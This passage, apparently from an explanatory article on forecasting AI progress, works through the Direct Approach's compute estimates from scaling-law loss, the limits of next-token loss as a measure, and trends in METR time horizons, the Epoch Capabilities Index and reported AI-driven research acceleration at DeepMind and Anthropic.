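In the second step, a judge begins with even odds and wants to be 90% sure. Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to ln 9, or 2.20 nats, of evidence. The judge is right nine times out of ten, so the average evidence is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla has an excess loss of 0.157 nats per token, so an ideal judge would need about 1.76/0.157, or 11 tokens, to recognise it. A person who is 50 times slower would need about 560 tokens, or about a page.

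To pass for 10,000 tokens with the same judge, a model needs an excess loss of 50 × 1.76/10,000, or 0.0088 nats, about one eighteenth of Chinchilla's. The compute required depends heavily on the loss formula. The last row of the next table uses the invented run from the previous section, which had a loss of 1.95 nats.

| Loss formula | Excess loss at the start, nats | Compute exponent | Extra compute needed |
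|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, corrected | 0.157 | 0.178 | 10 million times |
| Chinchilla, original | 0.24 | 0.154 | 2 billion times |
| Skaling, Meta's runs | 0.81 | 0.10 | more than 10^19 times |

Barnett and Besiroglu used the original constants, so the correction that Besiroglu and others published a year later cuts the estimate in this example about 200-fold. The Skaling fit would raise it by many more orders of magnitude. The method treats the fitted floor as the entropy of human text, so any error in the floor carries over to the forecast. If the floor is too high, the model's text will still be distinguishable from human text when the formula predicts that it no longer is.

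The other steps have weaknesses too:

- **The judge reads the wrong text.** Researchers measure loss on human writing, while the judge would be reading the model's. The evidence per token is not the same in the two cases. For the toy source from the first section, with true odds of 0.8 to 0.2 and a model that assigns 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.20 bits per symbol on the source's output and 0.14 on the model's.
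- **Two inputs are guesses.** Epoch staff estimated the slowdown and the required length, and the study averaged their answers. The central 70% of the range runs from about 10 to 289 for the slowdown and from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length.
- **Passing for an average writer isn't expertise.** A perfect imitator of web pages would reproduce their mistakes as well. Passing for an expert means matching expert writing, whose scaling law may differ from the one for general text.

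Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, explains the first step with the example of a code repository that nobody can tell from an expert programmer's. The argument is most convincing for code, because the judge can run the program. It is less convincing for a lab report, which can look right even if nobody did the experiment.

Barnett and Besiroglu call their estimate highly speculative. Their first distribution gave a noticeable probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used, so they had to revise it to account for the fact that no such model had appeared. They proposed measuring the slowdown by having volunteers read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person had written it. They also proposed testing the choice of length by comparing the method's answers for chess and Go with the compute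 that programs really needed.

Epoch AI later built an interactive model that combined the method with estimates of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Its default settings gave 2036 as the median year for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI warns that the output is illustrative and isn't the authors' overall view. An upper bound is also hard to test, because models that do valuable work much earlier don't contradict it, though they make it less useful.

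### What next-token loss leaves out

The studies by Huang and Tan cover only base models. Developers now train their products further, often with reinforcement learning, and many models write out long reasoning before they answer. Huang and colleagues point out that models with further training are no longer general-purpose compressors, because they have learned to predict answers to requests rather than arbitrary text. These models' loss on ordinary text may therefore get worse even as their test scores rise.

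A model's loss also doesn't measure what it can do by reasoning. Suppose a web page contains the line 4,871 × 3,296 = 16,054,816. A model that can work out only the first and last digits in a single step has to guess the other six, which adds about 20 bits to its loss. If allowed to write out the multiplication first, it can get every digit right, but its loss on the page doesn't change because the page doesn't include the working. Much of the recent improvement in models is in what they can work out this way.

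Tools widen the gap between a model's loss and what it can do, because a model that can run a program or search the web may solve tasks it could not solve by prediction alone. Marcus (2026), in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that much of the recent progress probably comes from code interpreters, automatic checks and the software around a model, more than from scaling the model. If he is right, a curve of loss against training compute will not show most of that progress. The contributions of tools and scaling are hard to separate, since a larger model also makes better use of the same tools.

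*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) proposes improving the measure by counting the bits in the message needed to specify a result to a whole system. The system may include a model, a search tool and a program that checks answers. Good tools shorten the message by supplying information that it would otherwise have to contain. Any such score therefore depends on which tools and how much compute the rules allow. The Hutter Prize's rule of counting everything in the decompressor would be impractical for a system that can search the web.

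The effect of longer reasoning is at least partly predictable. Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to forecast the gains larger models would get from writing out their steps and from taking the most common of several answers. They based the forecasts on benchmark scores rather than loss.

### Trends in ability over time

Many forecasters now extrapolate abilities directly over time. The best-known measure is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days under an earlier version of the test. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder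 to measure*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers.

Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold each year. Training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, which by the corrected Chinchilla formula would cut Chinchilla's excess loss by a quarter and its whole loss by 2%. By the Direct Approach, that would make the text a model can pass off as a person's only a third longer. The comparison is loose, because producing such text is different from completing tasks. Still, the gap is too wide for pretraining loss alone to explain the rise in horizons, at least by the Direct Approach's method.

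The horizons are also imprecise. METR's note on their limitations (2026) gives 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It explains that a horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace at 50% success, not how long the model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

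Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that the tasks are all in software. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, so using 50% affects the level more than the rate of growth. Nobody has reliable figures for 99%, because measuring it would take many more tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such benchmark charts with records of how AI performs inside companies, where it completes much shorter tasks and the length of those tasks grows more slowly. OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, supports the finding that the tasks are shorter. In October, OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That share was up from 23% in March, however, so progress on real work was also fast. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with clear instructions and checkable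 answers, which probably explains much of the gap.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous one. The index covers more kinds of ability than METR's horizons, but both rely on tasks that are easy to check.

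None of these trends shows how much extra compute contributed, and developers give conflicting accounts. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, which the Russian technology site iXBT summarises in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), uses an internal index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power, not to AI's help with research.

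A few weeks later, Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reported that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed faster progress to AI systems that help develop their successors. The October report uses measurements of one model, while his remarks came in a newspaper interview and cover several later releases, so both may be partly right. Neither gives the share of progress that came from compute.

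For a study of Anthropic, METR's staff had access to internal data on training, compute and unreleased models from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, with wide uncertainty. Compute was still growing throughout, so these findings explain only the acceleration, not all of the progress.

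The evidence for the acceleration depends partly on models the public can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could still fit a steady trend with a single jump. On the Epoch index, adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. METR says the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. It also says the published version leaves out most of the evidence it considered most useful, because Anthropic removed it. Even a speed-up near the low end matters for forecasts based on compute, because a curve fitted to earlier models assumes a constant rate of software progress, and at Anthropic that rate has probably changed.
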